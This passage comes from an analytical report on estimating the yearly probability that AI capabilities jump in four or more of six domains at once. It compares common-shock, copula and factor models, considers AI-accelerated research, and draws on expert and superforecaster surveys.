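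There are 15 ways to choose four domains from six, so in a year with a shock, the chance that exactly four jump is 15 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2², or 24.6%. The chance is 39.3% for exactly five and 26.2% for all six, so at least four jump in 90.1% of shock years.

In a year without a shock, the same formula with 2.7% in place of 0.8 gives a chance of only 0.0007% that at least four domains jump. Weighting the two kinds of year gives

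0.03 × 0.901 + 0.97 × 0.000007 = 2.7%

| Domains that jump in a year | Common shock | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 73.5% |
| One | 13.6% | 23.2% |
| Two or three | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| Four or more | 2.7% | 0.0086% |

At least one domain jumps in 17.6% of years, compared with 26.5% under independence. A broad jump is about 300 times as likely.

Almost every broad jump in this model comes from a shock, so the probability of a broad jump is very close to the shock rate times the chance that a shock moves at least four domains. A better estimate of each domain's 5% yearly chance of a jump would hardly change the result. The 5% mainly limits how high the shock rate can be. With a reach of 0.8, shocks can't occur in more than 6.25% of years, or each domain would jump more than 5% of the time.

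We can check how much the results depend on the common-shock model by comparing it with a Gaussian copula. When one domain jumps in the common-shock model, any other given domain jumps 40% of the time. A Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.7 gives nearly the same figure, 39%. Under that copula, the chance of at least four jumps is 2.3%, compared with 2.7% under the common-shock model, and the chance of all six is 0.5%, compared with 0.8%. When two models give similar probabilities for pairs of domains, the choice between them matters less here than the shock rate.

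### How much the inputs matter

The table below shows the yearly chance of a broad jump for other shock rates and reaches, with each domain's marginal kept at 5%.

| Chance that a shock moves a given domain | Shocks in 1% of years | 3% of years | 5% of years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.08% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.3% | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| 0.8 | 0.9% | 2.7% | 4.5% |

The calculated probabilities differ by a factor of nearly 60, but all are far above the figure that assumes independence. The probability of a broad jump rises more than proportionally with reach, because a broad jump needs several successes at once. At a 3% shock rate, raising the reach from 0.3 to 0.8 makes a broad jump about 13 times as likely.

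A real shock is unlikely to affect every domain equally. Suppose a new reinforcement learning method has a 0.9 probability of causing a jump in a domain where a computer can check the answers, and a 0.1 probability in any other domain. If such a shock occurs in 3% of years, the yearly chance of a broad jump is 2.8% when five domains on the list are checkable and 0.13% when only two are. The choice of domains can therefore change the estimate about twentyfold, even among forecasters who agree about AI itself.

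Delays between developers also lower the probability of a broad jump. If a shock reaches three domains at once and the other three five months later, all six jumps fall in the same calendar year only 58% of the time, which reduces the probability from 2.7% to 1.6%. A forecast about any 12-month period, instead of a calendar year, would avoid this problem.

*On the modelling of multivariate counts with Cox processes* (2020) describes a more flexible version where a shock raises the rate of later events in one or more series. This version suits a training method that takes a year or two to spread, but using it also requires an estimate of how quickly the effect fades.

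### Shock rates from the release record

The record of AI releases gives rough values for the shock rate and the reach. The ECI covers roughly five years, and reasoning models are the clearest common shock in that period. If shocks arrived in 3% of years, a five-year period would have about a 14% chance of containing at least one. The record doesn't rule out a 3% rate, but a higher rate fits it better.

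Under the half-year threshold, o1 jumped in three of five domains, so we can use a reach of 0.6. If the threshold is a full extra year, science no longer counts, because only physics gained enough. That leaves mathematics and probably software, which gives a reach of 0.4.

| Reading of the record | Shock rate | Reach | Yearly chance of a broad jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shock, half-year jumps | 20% | 0.6 | 11% |
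| One shock, one-year jumps | 20% | 0.4 | 4% |
| Two shocks, half-year jumps | 40% | 0.5 | 14% |

The number of shocks depends on whether Anthropic's speed-up was a late copy of OpenAI's break, as nostalgebraist suggests, or the result of AI assistance, as METR suggests. The 0.5 in the last row is a guess, because nobody has measured how many domains a second shock reached.

These readings also require marginal probabilities above 5%. A shock in 20% of years with a reach of 0.6 gives every domain at least a 12% chance of jumping, which is compatible with the 21% calculated earlier for half-year jumps. For one-year jumps, shocks alone give each domain an 8% chance, so that reading is inconsistent with a 5% marginal.

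Forecasters will probably overestimate the average reach of a shock if they count only the shocks that everyone noticed. People remember reasoning models because they moved several domains, but a new method that moves only one is easy to overlook. For example, Cotra and Denain found a break in OpenAI's pretraining loss that barely showed in the general indexes. Counting it as a shock would raise the shock rate and lower the average reach.

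Five domains at one release are also a tiny sample. An observed reach of three in five has a 95% interval of 0.15 to 0.95. Even if reach is narrowed to between 0.4 and 0.8, shock rates from 5% to 40% give a yearly chance of a broad jump anywhere from 0.9% to 36%.

### Dynamic factor models

The common-shock model treats every year as either ordinary or exceptional. A dynamic factor model instead lets general capability have better and worse years of any size. Economists use such models to estimate the state of an economy from many indicators that arrive at different times. A simple version for AI has two equations:

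*fₜ* = *fₜ*₋₁ + *g* + *uₜ*

*yⱼₜ* = *aⱼ* + *λⱼfₜ* + *eⱼₜ*

The common factor *f* grows by an average of *g* each year, plus a surprise *u*. After a logit transformation, the score *y* in domain *j* is the sum of a constant *aⱼ*, the factor multiplied by its loading *λⱼ*, and a domain-specific part *e*. Since models rarely lose a skill for long, *e* should carry over from one year to the next.

To forecast, we draw values for *u* and for the change in each *e*, calculate the six scores, count the jumps, and repeat many times. The distribution of *u* can have a heavy tail, which makes the most extreme years more likely to be broad.

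The model is most useful for deciding whether a new gain is general or specific. Suppose the factor's yearly surprise has a standard deviation of 1, every loading is 0.8, and the specific surprises have a standard deviation of 0.6. If a mathematics score is two units above trend and no other scores are available, the best estimate of the factor's surprise is +1.6, so we would expect software to be about 1.3 units above trend.

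If three other domains then turn out to be exactly on trend, the estimate for the factor falls to +0.55, and the model attributes about 1.6 of the two units in mathematics to mathematics alone. If all four domains were instead two units above trend, the estimate would rise to +2.2.

This also makes good use of sparse data, because a missing score only makes the estimate less certain. The latent model that Hardy and colleagues fitted to open models already has several of the necessary parts: a general ability, an ability specific to each benchmark, the effect of model size on each of these, and the covariance that size doesn't explain. A forecaster would have to add the time dimension.

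A serious weakness of this method is that the loadings come from past models and may not hold when the source of progress changes. Suppose writing had a loading of 0.8 when progress came mostly from larger training runs, but has a loading of only 0.2 on the next advance in reinforcement learning. After a factor surprise of 2.5 units, the model would predict a gain in writing of 2 units above trend. That would count as a jump if the threshold is the top 5% of years (1.64 units here), but the true gain would be only 0.5 units.

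A new method can also create a new factor. A factor model fitted to scores from before September 2024 could not represent reasoning training, because earlier AI systems didn't differ from one another in whether they had it. Under that factor model, o1's pattern of gains would have been an extremely unlikely combination of ordinary surprises. One remedy is to add a spare factor that stays at zero in most years but has a small chance of switching on, which combines the factor model with a common shock. Forecasters would still have to guess the spare factor's size and which metrics it would affect.

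A factor model also provides no information about skills that its benchmarks don't test. Zhu excluded MMMU-Pro, the only benchmark in the set that used images, from the main analysis because requiring it would have cut the sample from 96 rows to at most 66. The resulting factor summarizes text-based tests fairly well, but it would be a poor basis for forecasting vision or robotics.

### One factor or two

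Pachocki's view of pretraining suggests a single factor, while Kaplan's evidence on reinforcement learning suggests at least two, pretraining and post-training. A second factor can make a broad jump more or less likely, depending on which domains it affects.

The table below assumes that each domain's yearly surprise is normally distributed and that a surprise in the top 5% counts as a jump. The percentages in the first column are shares of the variance in each domain's surprises.

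| What drives the surprises | At least four of six jump |
|---|---|
| Pretraining explains 35% in every domain, and the rest is specific | 0.6% |
| Pretraining explains 70% in every domain | 2.3% |
| Pretraining and post-training each explain 35% in every domain, independently | 2.3% |
| Pretraining explains 70% in three domains, and post-training 70% in the other three, independently | 0.3% |

A second factor that every domain shares raises the chance of a broad jump from 0.6% to 2.3%. A forecaster who measures only log-perplexity would miss this factor, because gains from post-training would look like independent random variation in each domain. When all the domains respond to the two factors in the same proportions, the factors together have the same effect as one stronger factor.

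If each factor affects different domains, a broad jump usually requires a good year for both factors. Its probability falls from 2.3% to 0.3%, even though each domain is as predictable from its own factor as before. Real domains are probably somewhere between these cases. For example, mathematics may depend heavily on both factors, while writing may depend mostly on pretraining.

The two factors may also depend on each other. If they correlate at 0.5 in the case where every domain shares both, the chance rises from 2.3% to 2.8%. At −0.5 it falls to 1.4%. (Both figures keep each domain's chance of a jump at 5%.)

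The correlation could plausibly be positive or negative. AI systems that speed up research could help with both pretraining and reinforcement learning, which would make their good years coincide. But Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining loss would push developers to get more out of reinforcement learning. One factor could then improve quickly in years when the other improves slowly.

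### If AI speeds up AI research

All of these calculations assume that the chance of a shock, the average rate of progress and the spread of the surprises will be the same next year as in the past. If AI systems speed up AI research, all three could change, and progress could accelerate in every domain at once without any new discovery.

The effect can be large even if the domains' surprises are independent. Suppose each domain normally gains one year of progress per year, with surprises that have a standard deviation of 0.61 years. If overall progress runs 1.7 times as fast, each domain gains an average of 0.7 extra years, so a further surprise of 0.3 years is enough for a one-year jump.

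| Speed of progress, compared with the earlier trend | Chance that a given domain jumps | At least four of six jump |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.0086% |
| 1.4 | 16% | 0.8% |
| 1.7 | 31% | 8% |
| 2 | 50% | 34% |

A 30% chance that next year's progress is 1.7 times as fast would therefore add about 2.4 percentage points to the probability of a broad jump, nearly as much as the whole common-shock example. A lasting speed-up is strictly a trend break, though, and would produce fewer jumps once the forecaster refitted the trend.

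A model of this process can badly underestimate how much AI speeds up progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI assistance is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. Their model allowed for AI speeding up research, so a model with constant rates would presumably have done worse.

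They responded by keeping only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate. In those futures, the median date for an AI that could replace a company's entire research staff is February 2027. The same method would work for a broad jump. Researchers could simulate many futures with different research speeds, discard those that conflict with current evidence, and count how many of the rest include a broad jump. The result can only be as good as the evidence used for filtering. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration within a year, but that much of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers.

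### Joint and conditional forecasts

Several surveys have asked about events that resemble a broad jump. In a pilot survey, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions, about a threefold acceleration in the growth of effective compute before 2029. Effective compute, which combines larger training runs with better algorithms, would have to grow as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

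| Median forecast of a threefold acceleration | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Without any condition | 20% | 8% |
| If AI beats human researchers on month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The condition more than doubled the superforecasters' estimate but barely changed the experts'. Both groups thought post-training was the part most likely to accelerate and that physical compute was unlikely to. These views fit a two-factor model better than a model with a single factor driven by scale.

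A forecaster's probability for a condition, multiplied by their probability of the outcome given that condition, can't exceed their unconditional probability of the outcome. A person who gave both of the superforecasters' medians, 8% unconditionally and 18% given the condition, could therefore assign the condition a probability of at most 8 ÷ 18, or 44%. Group medians don't have to follow this rule, and these are only suggestive because they came from 18 participants, some of whom disagreed by orders of magnitude.

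The institute's larger Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has made forecasts about a "rapid" scenario that combines many capabilities. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the average expert gave a 23% chance that the world would closely match it by 2030. However, the experts were estimating what share of the panel would later choose that scenario as the best match, which is not quite the same as the scenario's probability.

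The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses an even broader threshold, which is met when most panellists agree that an affordable AI system outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it does, a 25% chance of happening by 2039. Multiplying the two gives about 20% by 2039. However, this is a joint forecast about a level of capability, which AI could reach through decades of steady progress without a broad jump.

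The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asks for the probability of various harms under specific scenarios of AI progress. These conditional probabilities help judge what a broad jump would lead to, but they don't give the probability of the jump itself.

Forecasts of single measures have also tended to miss in the same direction. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected METR's time horizon at 80% reliability to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview before the survey closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that experts, superforecasters and the public had all underestimated progress over the previous 18 months. Agreement between these groups is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, and a forecaster who underestimates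 progress in mathematics is likely to underestimate it in software too.

None of these surveys includes a direct question about how likely several named capabilities are to jump in the same year. Adding two conditional questions would help a lot in estimating that probability. Suppose a forecaster gives each domain a 5% chance of a jump in a given year, a 40% chance that software jumps if mathematics does, and a 77% chance that biology jumps if both do. When two domains have already jumped, a common shock is almost certainly the cause, so its reach (the chance that it makes a given domain jump) is about 0.77. The shock rate is then roughly 0.05 × 0.4 ÷ 0.77², or 3.4% a year. These answers imply that the yearly chance of a broad jump is a little under 3%.
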